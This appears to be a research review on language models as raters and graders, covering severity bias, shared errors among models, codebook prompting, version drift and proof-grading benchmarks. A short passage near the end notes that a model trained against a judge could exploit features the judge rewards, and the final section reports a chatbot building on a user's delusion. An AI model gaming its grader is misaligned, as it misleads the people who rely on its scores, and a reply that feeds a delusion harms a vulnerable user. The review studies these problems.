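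*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) looked for the same habits in twelve models. Each model scored 977 Brazilian practice essays from 0 to 1,000, and eleven of them also scored 1,400 essays from US students.

The clearest difference was in severity. On the Brazilian essays, the most lenient model averaged 30 points above the human scores and the harshest 189 points below. Correlations with the human scores barely reflected this. Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both had a correlation of 0.53, but one averaged 40 points below the human scores and the other 189. On the US essays, the averages of the two trained human raters differed by about 1 percent of the scale, while the models' averages spanned 15 to 33 percent. This comparison favors the humans somewhat, because it compares the extremes of eleven models with a single pair of people. With a fairer measure of spread, the models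 still varied 8 to 15 times as much. The humans had also trained for the task, unlike the models, which Sunkavalli likens to untrained raters.

When models and humans scored the same essays on the same qualities, no model showed more halo than the more affected of the two human raters. Sunkavalli's planned comparison suggested that models might show more, but it used different essays and rubrics for the models and the humans. Sunkavalli considers it an open question whether models show more halo than people.

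Central tendency varied across essay sets. In two of the four US sets, all eleven models were relatively generous to weak essays and harsh on strong ones. The third set showed no such pattern, and the fourth showed the reverse.

Models and people can both misuse the same rating scale. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine models rate social media comments with a hate speech questionnaire written for people. On some questions with five answers, the models' use of the answers didn't follow the intended order from mild to severe. The models still agreed well with each other, with an alpha of 0.76 on the question about violence. The questionnaire's developers had earlier found a similar problem in human ratings of one question and reduced its five answers to two.

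Models can be harsher or more lenient than human graders. In *Using Large Language Models to Assess Teachers' Pedagogical Content Knowledge* (2025), the language model was the most lenient grader and an older machine-learning program was the strictest. The human raters were in between, but their scoring varied more from one scenario to the next.

Human coders and models both have biases, but a single model's bias can affect every task in a study. Stein and colleagues spread their tasks evenly over four coders. If one of the four had Q's habit and the other three made no errors, the study would report 22 percent doing mathematics when the true figure was 25 percent. Double coding would also expose the problem, because that coder would keep disagreeing with the others. If Q coded everything, the study would report 13 percent, and there would be no disagreement to expose the error. The one advantage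 is that a single stable bias is easier to measure and correct than many different ones.

Using several models isn't necessarily equivalent to using a panel of people. Eleven of Sunkavalli's twelve models scored the Brazilian essays lower than the human graders did, so averaging all twelve would still give a grade 88 points too low. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) found that models also tend to make the same individual mistakes. On the errors about which Jev, a cheap model that only chooses among fixed answers, was most confident, three language models from other companies gave the same wrong answer 96 percent of the time. Independent errors would have coincided about half the time.

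Some of these shared mistakes may be faults in the human labels. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026), three models all disagreed with the human vote on 15.8 percent of comparisons, compared with the 3.5 percent expected if their errors were independent. But each vote came from a single user, and three good judges would all disagree with a vote that reflected an unusual preference.

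A bias that affects every item does less harm in comparisons if it affects both sides equally. Suppose 25 percent of the tasks in one textbook are doing mathematics and 15 percent in another. If Q recognizes 52 percent of them in each, it reports 13 and 8 percent, which puts the books in the right order. But suppose the first book prints diagrams with most of its open problems, and Q tends to classify tasks with diagrams as procedures. If Q recognizes only 30 percent of the doing-mathematics tasks in the first book and 80 percent in the second, it reports 7.5 and 12 percent, which wrongly ranks the second book as more demanding.

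## Do coder training, double coding and adjudication work for models?

A research team whose coder has Judge Q's habit can retrain the coder, have someone else code the same tasks, and settle their disagreements. Each of these steps has an equivalent for models. Examples in the prompt take the place of training, and they seem to help. A second model is a weaker check than a second person, because models from different companies tend to be wrong about the same items.

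### Training with examples

The closest equivalent to anchor examples is few-shot prompting, in which the prompt includes some items with their correct labels. Fox and colleagues tried this in December 2025 with Gemini and Coteach, on the same twelve tasks. Each tool received the TAG and eight other middle school tasks, two per level, with the experts' labels but no explanations.

Gemini's accuracy rose from 58 to 67 percent (seven tasks to eight), and Coteach's rose from 50 to 75 percent (six tasks to nine), which only returned it to its October score. Each tool coded each task once per condition, so some of the gain could be variation between runs. Fox and colleagues also converted the TAG to a different file format when they added the examples, so the examples may not account for all of the improvement.

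The examples did not help the two tools classify the doing-mathematics tasks. They got three of six attempts right without the examples and two with them. Neither tool classified the shaded-rectangle task correctly in either condition. Fox and colleagues suggest rewording the rubric to stress that tasks at this level lack a known procedure.

Human trainees also hear why the experts chose a label. Xiong, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave a model such reasons in *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement*. They had GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, score 500 student narratives from each of three grades on a scale from 0 to 4. Their redesigned prompt gave, for every example, the evidence in the student's text and an explanation of the score. It also defined the skill being scored and told the model to check whether something else, such as length or copying,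 could explain the evidence. The table shows the model's agreement with the human scores, measured by quadratic weighted kappa.

| Prompt | Grade 6 | Grade 7 | Grade 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no examples | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Ordinary, examples with scores | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Redesigned, no examples | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Redesigned, examples with scores and reasons | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
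| Two human raters with each other | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

Examples added about 0.06 with the ordinary prompt and 0.12 to 0.18 with the redesigned one. The reasons probably account for part of the difference, but Xiong and colleagues say the redesign also improved the choice of examples. The model still overused the score of 2 with every version of the prompt. It did so most when told to reason step by step without the redesigned instructions, giving a 2 to 59 percent of the narratives, compared with 20 percent for the human raters.

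### Rewriting the codebook for a model

Most existing datasets contain human labels but not the reasons for them. In *Through the Judge's Eyes*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) tried to reconstruct those reasons and use them to write a better codebook. They had a model rate each item sixteen times, writing out its reasoning each time, and kept the first explanation that led to the same rating the human gave. A language model then condensed these explanations into step-by-step instructions and fuller descriptions of each score.

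Four models (Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3.1) rated new items, including student essays, short stories and translations, with the old and new codebooks. The models' average rank correlation with human ratings (Kendall's tau) rose from 0.316 to 0.361, and the intraclass correlation among the four models rose from 0.580 to 0.621. Both gains are modest, though the correlation with human scores on student essays rose a little more, from 0.42 to 0.49.

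For ratings of how engaging a story was, by contrast, the new codebook raised the correlation with human ratings from 0.30 to 0.38, but agreement among the models fell from 0.88 to 0.81. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the old codebook had produced superficial agreement by encouraging a bias that the models shared. If so, a team that chose between the codebooks by how well its models agreed would have chosen the worse one.

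If all sixteen attempts at an item miss the human rating, the method keeps no reasoning from that item to use in the new codebook. Judge Q misplaces the same 12 doing-mathematics tasks every time, so those tasks would contribute nothing. Rewriting the codebook this way therefore seems better suited to making a model consistent than to correcting an error it makes every time.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a small model directly on human ratings. Its average correlation with human ratings on new items was 0.20 before training. It rose to 0.28 when the training data included the reconstructed reasons, but was 0.19 when the data had only the ratings.

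### Definitions or ordinary meanings?

A model may have the whole codebook in its prompt and still apply a label's usual meaning instead of the codebook's definition. Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, studied this risk with three codebooks from political science. One of them, on violence in Pakistan, classifies a fight between a crowd and the police as a "violent political demonstration" rather than a riot, so a coder who relies on everyday English will get it wrong.

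Halterman and Keith propose behavioral tests, in which a researcher changes the input in a controlled way and checks whether the model's answers respond as they should. Many of these tests need no human labels, so a team can run them before it pays for any coding. The open models they tried, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, had trouble following the codebooks from a prompt alone. Further training on human-coded examples improved performance by up to 55 percent. Those models are small and more than two years old, so the results are weak evidence about current ones, but the tests would work on any model.

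A simple version for the TAG would replace the names of the four levels with neutral letters and keep the definitions. If a model follows the definitions, its codes should hardly change. In everyday English, all twelve of Fox and colleagues' tasks are "doing mathematics", yet the tools rarely used that label, so they were not just following its name. The word "procedures" may have had more influence, because almost every mathematics task involves some procedure and the names of both middle levels contain the word. If the tools chose the middle levels less often with neutral letters, the names would be part of the reason they favor those levels.

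Following a codebook's definitions isn't enough if they leave something out. *What is a protest anyway?* (Halterman and Keith, 2025) compares four codebooks that define "protest". One requires at least three people and excludes labor strikes, another requires "a large number" and includes strikes, and a third sets no minimum size. If a definition doesn't mention strikes, human coders tend to ask during the pilot round whether they count, and the researchers have to decide. A model just returns a plausible label. Halterman and Keith call this failing silently, and their simulations show that a more accurate model does not remove the resulting bias.

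The TAG has similar gaps. For example, it does not specify which student a grader should assume. A model that must answer with one of four levels cannot point out these gaps. Stein and colleagues' coders could choose "other" and write a phrase. A prompt can offer the same option, although a model may not use it as sensibly as the coders did.

### Drift after an update

A model with a fixed version and prompt doesn't tire or learn on the job, so it should not drift gradually as human coders do. But a company can suddenly change a model's behavior by updating it. Between October and December 2025, Gemini went from version 2.5 Flash to 3 Flash. Coteach's maker doesn't publish version information, so users can't tell whether or when Coteach changed.

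Gemini scored 58 percent both times, but the second time it miscoded three tasks it had previously coded correctly and correctly coded three it had previously miscoded. Fox and colleagues point out that a published accuracy figure would not show these changes. Coteach fell from 75 to 50 percent, miscoding four tasks it had previously coded correctly and correctly coding one it had previously miscoded. Because there was only one run in October, some of these changes might have appeared even without an update.

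The same three tasks went wrong in both tools: the equivalents of 1/2 and 1/4, the light-bulb problem that says to set up a proportion, and the T-shirt price table. Suppose a team had used Gemini and Coteach as its two coders and checked for drift by comparing them. The tools were both right or both wrong on eight of the twelve tasks in October and nine in December, so they would have seemed slightly more alike even though their average accuracy had fallen from 67 to 54 percent.

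Recoding a fixed set of items is the remedy for drift in a model, as it is for human coders who drift together. It is much easier with a model, which can recode hundreds of items in minutes and has no access to its earlier answers if each item starts a new conversation. Researchers have to compare the codes item by item, because a comparison of totals would have missed the changes in Gemini's codes.

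### Why two models are not two coders

Running one model twice won't expose a fixed habit like Judge Q's, but a second or third model might not share the habit.

Suppose three judges classify tasks as high or low demand, and each is right 76 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority vote is right about 85 percent of the time (0.76³ + 3 × 0.76² × 0.24). If they are all wrong about the same tasks, the majority vote is still right only 76 percent of the time.

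The correlation between two judges' errors is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they always coincide. Real judges fall somewhere in between. The table shows how this correlation affects two judges who are each right 76 percent of the time.

| Error correlation | Both wrong | Agree | Right when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 64% | 91% |
| 0.21 | 10% | 71% | 87% |
| 0.39 | 13% | 78% | 83% |
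| 0.56 | 16% | 84% | 81% |
| 1 | 24% | 100% | 76% |

As the judges' errors overlap more, they agree more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence that the judges are correct. A researcher who looked only at the third column would prefer the judges at the bottom of the table.

The three correlations in the middle rows come from real models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. The correct answer was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. The average error correlation was 0.39. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

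$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,\bar{\rho}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of judges and $\bar{\rho}$ is their average error correlation. Kohli's panel is worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent judges. An unlimited number of judges with this correlation would be worth only about 2.6.

The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0 percent of the items, and the best single model on 71.8 percent. Kohli estimates that nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94 percent. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9 percent of the time. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the options and adding randomness to the answers made almost no difference. Asking the models to reason before answering raised the correlation to 0.46 and lowered the majority's accuracy to 69 percent.

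Many of these items are ambiguous, so some of the shared errors may be sensible minority readings. But on the items where at least 80 percent of people agreed, the nine models were still equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges. Kohli estimates that ten people would be equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8. That estimate is probably too high, because Kohli simulated it by drawing each answer at random from the pool of human answers, which removes any habits that particular people share.

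The errors of newer and more accurate models overlap even more. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better of two answers. Ten judges built from small open models had an error correlation of 0.21. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were 91 to 93 percent accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, making the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. On a second set of answers, about safety, the three averaged 71 percent accuracy, and their majority vote was only 68 percent accurate.

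*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that more accurate models share more of their errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. At least one model was right on 98 percent of the questions, but a majority vote of 15 models scored 84 percent, which was lower than the best single model's 91 percent. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors in three models' forecasts had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for typical human forecasters.

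Models sometimes disagree badly. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025) had three small models judge whether a chatbot's medical answers recommended things like seeing a doctor. Their average kappa was 0.118. On one question, two of the models agreed 98 percent of the time with a kappa of zero, because nearly every judgment was "no". On the other two questions, one model labeled almost everything "yes". Double coding worked here because it showed the researchers that they shouldn't trust any one of these judges. Disagreement between models shows that at least one of them is applying the rules differently, just as it does with people, but agreement between models proves less than agreement between people.

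### Examiners and models on the Thai bar exam

Disagreement between human coders can also reveal a gap in the rules. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn et al., 2026), three qualified examiners and 26 models scored the same 15 essay answers from 0 to 10. All of them received the question, the official grading rules and a model answer. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.36 for the examiners and 0.77 for the three models studied most closely (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro).

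Almost all of the gap came from one of the three exam questions. On the ten answers to the other two, alpha was 0.75 for both groups. On the disputed question, three candidates reached the right conclusion without citing the section of law that decides the case, and the grading rules don't specify how serious that omission is. One examiner considered the reasoning unusable and gave scores of 1, 1 and 2, while the other two gave scores from 6 to 8.

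The models did not split in the same way. On those three answers, 22 of the 26 models gave an average score of at least 5, and three others averaged between 4.5 and 5. Only GPT-5.4 Nano came close to the strict examiner's scores, with an average of 2.3, though it gave one of the answers 5.5. The explanations from the three main models all mentioned the missing section, so these models had not overlooked it.

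A team that looked at the examiners' scores would soon find the gap in the rules and could fix it. The three main models' scores would give the team little reason to look for it, because their alpha on the disputed question was 0.68. Similarly, ten of the eleven AI tools chose the same level for the disputed T-shirt task.

The study doesn't show that models grade more reliably than trained examiners. The researchers deliberately gave the examiners no joint training before the scoring, and such training usually raises agreement. The dispute also rests on three answers and one strict examiner, and the 95 percent interval for the examiners' alpha runs from −0.09 to 0.71.

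### Settling disagreements between models

Adjudication covers only the tasks on which the judges disagree, so the person who settles them never sees an error that both judges make. The two judges with an error correlation of 0.56 disagree on 16 percent of the tasks, and a person who settled every disagreement correctly would raise accuracy from 76 to 84 percent. If the judges' errors were independent, the person would have to settle 36 percent of the tasks, but accuracy would reach 94 percent. Because judges can share errors, the person also needs to check a random sample of the tasks on which they agree.

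A stronger model could settle the disagreements for less money. It is most likely to help if its errors differ from those of the first judges. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and small open ones, so a leading model could correct many of the small models' errors, but then it might as well code everything itself. When Hossain and colleagues added five small judges to six leading ones, the majority's accuracy rose from 90.0 to 91.5 percent. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 reached 93.3 percent by themselves.

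A more able model doesn't grade much better when the rules are unclear. Eight of the models in the Thai study also sat the exam, and the examiners graded their answers without knowing that any candidate was a model. Claude Opus 4.6 earned 20 of 30 points and Grok 4.1 Fast earned 8, but as judges they gave the disputed answers nearly the same average scores, 6.0 and 6.5.

Models can also discuss a case among themselves. In Liu and colleagues' system, one model lists the errors in a medical answer, and other models criticize the list until they all approve it or reach the limit on rounds. The system is for answers that no clinician has labelled, so the critics' approval has to substitute for a clinician's check. That approval is weak evidence if the critics share the first model's errors. As with human coders, each model's first answers are worth keeping.

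None of these studies compares the three methods on the same disagreements. A stronger model may well be good enough to settle disagreements caused by slips in applying a clear rule. If the rule is unclear, settling the case means deciding what the category should include, and the researchers should make that decision themselves and write it into the codebook.

### Agreement with one settled label

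Whoever settles a disagreement, the result is usually a single label, and researchers then count how often a model matches it. Xiong and colleagues explain why that is not enough. They use evidence-centered design, an approach to building tests that treats each score as the conclusion of an argument. Agreement with human raters supports the argument, but the score should also be based on relevant features of the student's work, not change when the prompt is reworded, and be equally accurate for different groups of students.

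A single label also hides legitimate differences between experts. Akarajaradwong and colleagues point out that choosing the model that agrees best with a panel's average favors the majority's reading of any unclear rule. If two of three examiners were lenient, a model that graded like the strict one would look like a poor judge. If the experts' codebook has gaps, a model that matched the experts perfectly would handle those gaps as they did.

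Keeping each expert's original code avoids some of this. If the experts first split between "procedures with connections" and "doing mathematics" on a task, researchers could report which code the model chose. They would then count the model's code as a clear error only if no expert had chosen it.

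## Can agreement with experts show that a model judges reasoning well?

Sorting a task by cognitive demand means choosing one label for a short text. To grade reasoning, a judge has to follow an argument, find any step that fails and decide how much the failure matters.

In the light-bulb problem from the TAG tasks, 4 of 96 sampled bulbs are defective, and students must decide whether a batch of 6,000 meets a 4 percent limit. It doesn't, because 4/96 of 6,000 is 250 bulbs and the limit allows only 240. Suppose one student rejects the batch because 4 out of 96 is more than 4 out of 100. A second adds 4 to 96 to get 100, adds 4 to the number of defective bulbs too, and rejects the batch because 8 percent is over the limit. A third sets up the right proportion but makes a division error, gets 205 and accepts the batch.

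A grader with an answer key would mark the first two right and the third wrong. A teacher who cares about reasoning would probably rank the third student above the second, by a margin that depends on the rubric.

### What has a checkable truth?

Models are good at checking final answers. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro compared final answers to olympiad problems with the correct ones. It agreed with human graders on 791 of 800 answers, and in eight of its nine errors it marked a right answer wrong.

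But an answer key doesn't guarantee that result. In *Can Language Models Grade Algebra Worked Solutions?*, Bhandari and Pardos had GPT-4o check 18,000 worked solutions to 20 algebra questions against the key. It agreed with human graders 91 percent of the time. On one question, however, it marked 44 percent of the solutions correct, while the humans marked only 17 percent correct. Taking the most common of ten verdicts left GPT-4o at 45 percent, so this error was systematic.

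In mathematics, a step also either follows from the previous ones or doesn't, but checking it can take an expert hours. A correct final answer is only a rough guide to whether the reasoning is sound. In *IMProofBench* (2025), a set of research-level problems, models' scores on questions with checkable answers correlated at just 0.51 with experts' ratings of their progress on the full problem.

Proof checkers such as Lean can establish whether a proof's steps are valid if someone writes the proof in the checker's formal language. But they can't establish whether the formal statement is the one people meant to prove. For *FormalTCS* (2026), a collection of formal proofs in theoretical computer science, experts therefore compared each formal theorem with the original and confirmed that its proof passed the checker. A formal proof may also fill a gap in the written proof, in which case the theorem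 is true but the written argument is still incomplete.

Whether an explanation is clear depends on the reader, so no checker can determine it. A proof that suits a specialist may be useless to a second-year student. There is also no fact about how many points a grader should deduct for a missing step. Agreement with suitable experts is about the best evidence available for these judgements. When the question is whether an answer or step is correct, however, expert agreement is a substitute for the truth, and a model that disagrees with the experts may be right.

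### An audit of 21 judges

The kind of label can change which judges look good. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 models from nine companies on three benchmarks. In each, the judge reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one.

| Benchmark | What the label records | Comparisons | Kappa, worst to best judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Which answer experts preferred, with ties allowed | 2,391 | 0.38 to 0.51 |
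| JudgeBench | Which answer is objectively correct | 350 | 0.27 to 0.88 |
| RewardBench | Which answer is the "chosen" one in a chosen-and-rejected pair | 2,981 | 0.62 to 0.90 |

On MT-Bench, which measures agreement with people's preferences, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B had similar kappas of 0.49 and 0.47. On JudgeBench, which tests whether a judge recognizes the correct answer, Claude scored 0.88 and Llama 0.28. For these two models, agreement with people's preferences gave little indication of how well they recognized correct answers.

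Exact agreement on MT-Bench was 34 to 41 percentage points higher than kappa. Chance agreement can't explain a gap that large, although Norman and colleagues, who stress the gap, attribute it to chance. With three equally common labels, 85 percent agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.78, but no judge had a kappa above 0.51.

The treatment of ties probably explains much of the difference. The exact agreement figures leave out the comparisons that people called ties, while kappa apparently includes them. Suppose people call 23 percent of the comparisons ties, and a judge never calls a tie but matches people on 85 percent of the rest. The judge then agrees with people on 65 percent of all the comparisons, and its kappa is 0.44, the median for the 21 judges. So the kappas on MT-Bench may be low largely because the judges rarely call ties.

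The audit also shows that repeatable verdicts can still be biased. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave nearly the same verdicts each time they judged the same pairs (alpha was 0.99 for both), but both favored answers based on their position. When Norman and colleagues showed every pair in both orders, the first answer should have won 50 percent of the time, but its share was off by 19 points for Qwen and 13 for Gemini. Swapping the order changed Qwen's verdict on 37 percent of the JudgeBench pairs.

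Norman and colleagues turned off or limited the models' built-in reasoning, so the same models might do better if they could think first.

### Grading whole proofs

Picking the better of two answers is easier than grading a single argument. Luong and colleagues also released IMO-GradingBench, a set of 1,000 model-written proofs that human experts had graded. Model judges saw only the problem and the proof, and chose one of four grades: correct, almost correct, partial or incorrect. The most accurate judge, OpenAI's o3, matched the experts on 54 percent of the proofs, which gives a kappa of roughly 0.39 because the four grades were about equally common. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched them on 44 percent.

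The same paper reports that a grader built on Gemini 2.5 Pro had a correlation of 0.93 with human experts on hard proofs. Both results can be true because the correlation compares average scores for 14 AI systems, each over 30 problems, so many errors on single proofs cancel. The grader also had a reference solution and marking guidelines. It may be good enough to rank AI systems, but marking a student's proof fairly requires accuracy on that proof. Luong and colleagues recommend using the grader alongside human graders when individual marks matter. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) later found that the grader's scores were close to those of experts who graded blind, but warns that it can be less accurate on AI-written proofs.

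In the largest of these tests, *QEDBENCH*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) recruited 48 experts to grade over 1,300 university-level proofs written by models. The work took the experts more than 1,000 hours. Where possible, two experts graded each problem independently and a third settled their disagreements. The experts passed 67.7 percent of the proofs. Seven models then graded the same proofs, and the table shows results for three of them.

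| Judge | Proofs passed | Flawed proofs passed | Sound proofs failed | Agreement with experts | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74% | 38% | 9% | 82% | 0.56 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 40% | 12% | 79% | 0.50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90% | 75% | 2% | 74% | 0.28 |

(Gonzalez and colleagues published the first two columns and DeepSeek's 12 percent. The other figures follow from those by arithmetic.)

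All three judges erred mainly by being too lenient. Llama passed three quarters of the flawed proofs, but it still agreed with the experts on 74 percent of all the proofs because most of them were sound. GPT-5.2 Pro did better, but the experts had rejected about one in six of the proofs it passed.

DeepSeek's overall pass rate was the closest to the experts', partly because its errors offset each other. For every 1,000 proofs, it passed about 128 flawed ones and failed about 83 sound ones, so its pass rate was only about 4.5 percentage points higher than the experts'.

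The direction of error also depended on the field. In combinatorics, where a proof often has to construct something new, Llama's scores averaged 0.36 too high on a scale from 0 to 1. In complex analysis, DeepSeek and Grok 4 gave scores about 0.15 too low, probably because they penalized proofs for omitting standard steps that the experts didn't expect to see. An average over fields would understate both errors.

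Agreement is much higher in some tests. *TCSAlgBench* (2026) cites one grader that matched human labels on 95 percent of 250 responses to false mathematical statements, and another that was over 90 percent accurate on 100 proofs after its developers had tuned the prompt. The first task may be easier, since the grader knows that the statement is false. One *TCSAlgBench* author also checked ten proofs that GPT-5.5 had accepted and found all ten correct. That result is still compatible with up to about a quarter of the accepted proofs being wrong, and checking accepted proofs can't reveal sound ones that GPT-5.5 rejected.

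These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how well experts agree with each other. *GTBench* (2026) reports both kinds of agreement for graduate-level graph theory proofs. On two sets of answers, the judge's kappa with individual experts ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, and the experts' kappas with each other ranged from 0.48 to 0.77. By this measure, the judge agreed with the experts nearly as well as they agreed with each other. But on one topic, the experts classified the main type of error as making things up, while the judge classified it as using the wrong algorithm.

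### How much does an error matter?

Experts can agree about what a proof says and still give it different marks. In Gonzalez and colleagues' rubric, a proof gets 0.9 if it fails to explain a fact and 0.75 if it contains a small logical mistake. A 0.9 is a pass and a 0.75 is not, so whether a proof passes can depend on whether the grader decides that the writer left something out or made a mistake.

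One of their problems concerns a network in which every set containing exactly half the points has many neighbors. If a proof applies this fact to a larger set without explaining why, the conclusion is still true, because the larger set contains a half-sized one and has at least as many neighbors. The rubric gives 0.9 if the writer clearly intended this reasoning, and 0.75 if the writer seems to think the assumption covers larger sets. The same omission can therefore lead to a pass or a fail, depending on what the grader thinks the writer believed.

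Judges can also be too strict about what a proof leaves unstated. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) tested judges on 21 research-level proofs, 10 of them flawed. Ordinary judges missed the flaws and complained about standard notation in sound proofs. A system that checked each step separately found the fatal error in all 10 flawed proofs but confirmed only 8 of the 11 sound ones. One of the other three divided by numbers that could be zero under the stated conditions. The human expert had accepted it because people in that field normally assume those numbers are positive.

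That system and the expert were both right, because the system judged what the proof said and the expert judged how specialists would read it. A rubric needs to specify which of these to grade, just as a grader of cognitive demand needs to know what kind of student to assume.

### Right verdict, wrong reason

*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collected 888 model-written proofs and had experts with PhD-level training analyze each one from beginning to end, because the first error is often a slip that anyone could repair and the fatal error comes later. A judge then had to accept or reject each proof and explain why. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, compared the explanation with the experts' analysis.

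| Judge | Sound proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected | Flawed proofs rejected for the right reason | Score for proving undergraduate problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% | 64.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% | 54.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 82.5% | 66.9% | 51.5% | 44.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% | 46.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% | 59.0 |
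| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2% | 38.7% | 32.0% | 20.5 |

GPT-5.5 rejected 73 percent of the flawed proofs, but in about a quarter of those rejections its explanation was wrong or incomplete. Claude rejected far fewer, but nearly always for the right reason. A test that recorded only the verdicts would give GPT-5.5 full credit for rejecting a flawed proof over a harmless error, even though a student who got that feedback would fix the wrong step.

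These error rates probably overstate how often the judges would be wrong about ordinary proofs. Kong and colleagues chose proofs on which a smaller model's verdict changed from one run to the next, and removed those that were easy to judge.

The table also shows a trade-off between accepting sound proofs and catching flawed ones. Kong and colleagues trained their own judge and accepted a proof only if the judge accepted it in all eight separate runs. This rule catches errors that the judge notices only sometimes, but it can also reject more sound proofs. If each run had an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly rejecting a sound proof, the rule would reject 34 percent of sound proofs. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) tries to keep more sound proofs by having one step propose errors and another check whether they are real, before experts review what is left.

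A judge's explanation may not be the reason for its verdict. In Gonzalez and colleagues' study, the judges had to give a score first and justify it only in response to a second prompt, so the justification could not have affected the score. An explanation given before the verdict can influence it, but won't necessarily do so.

A student can copy a sound argument without understanding it, and a model can write a tidy derivation for an answer it reached some other way. A grade for a written argument is therefore evidence about the argument itself. Finding out how the student or model reached the answer takes other evidence, such as how they handle a changed version of the problem.

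### Can a judge grade reasoning it could not produce?

Checking an argument can be easier than inventing one, because one bad step is enough to reject it. But a judge that can't solve the problem may not detect that an argument skips a difficult case, because it may not identify that case on its own.

Kong and colleagues' results suggest that skill at proving is neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for judging proofs well. Claude Opus 4.8 was second only to GPT-5.5 at proving undergraduate problems but accepted 62 percent of the flawed proofs. GLM-5.2 was a weaker prover and accepted only 33 percent. The weakest prover, gpt-oss-120b, was also a poor judge, accepting 61 percent.

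Yet gpt-oss-120b also compared the judges' explanations with the experts' analyses, and human experts agreed with its assessments 96.7 percent of the time. For this task, it was given an expert's analysis and only had to tell whether two texts identified the same problem. A reference solution can likewise let a judge grade arguments that it couldn't have written. But a valid argument may look nothing like the reference. Luong and colleagues found that their grader was sometimes too harsh on correct but unconventional solutions, even though it had a reference for every problem.

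### Do judges reward fluent mistakes?

According to *IMProofBench*, model-written proofs often contain just one false claim or unjustified assumption that makes the problem much easier, and the models present it confidently, for example as a "well-known result". Different models sometimes make the same error, so a reader who compares their answers may mistake the match for confirmation.

The benchmarks show that judges accept many such proofs, but not that style is the reason. Gonzalez and colleagues found that the grading of two judges, Qwen 2.5 Max and Llama 4 Maverick, correlated only weakly (about 0.16) with the amount of mathematical typesetting in a proof. GPT-5.2 Pro showed no such relationship. Length seems to matter even less. In the audit by Norman and colleagues, the correlation between a judge's verdict and the two answers' difference in length was about 0.01 at most.

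A direct test would give judges the same flawed argument in a polished version and a clumsy one. It would also include sound arguments in clumsy prose. Teachers see these every day, but these benchmarks hardly cover them because models wrote the proofs. Even Bhandari and Pardos's algebra solutions came from models. A judge could have learned to mark students down for clumsy writing, and none of these agreement figures would show it.

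If a judge rewards surface features, people who know this can exploit it, and so can a model trained to get high marks from that judge. Agreement with experts that was measured before there was an incentive to get high marks from the judge may not hold afterwards.

### What an average over criteria hides

Many rubrics divide a judgement into separate questions, and a judge may be reliable on only some of them. Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, studied whether models can tell if a chatbot responded safely to a user showing signs of psychosis. They wrote 16 messages based on published clinical cases, collected replies from four chatbots, and asked seven yes-or-no questions about each reply, such as whether it validated a delusion.

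Two people answered all 448 questions separately, with a kappa of 0.80, and then settled their disagreements. Against the settled answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a kappa of 0.75, Qwen 0.68 and Kimi 0.56, which averages 0.66. The kappas for single questions ranged from 0.34 to 1.00.

A majority vote of the three models scored 0.74 overall. Its kappa was 0.97 on whether the reply failed to suggest professional help, but only 0.34 on whether the reply encouraged or added to the user's delusion. A judge can answer the first question by looking for a sentence that recommends a doctor or therapist. The second requires working out what the user believes and whether the reply builds on it. One user described green shadows that were trying to steal their powers, and Llama suggested creating a protective barrier, either "physical or metaphysical". If a reply recommended both a therapist and a barrier,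 the judges would probably recognize the referral but might miss that the barrier builds on the delusion.

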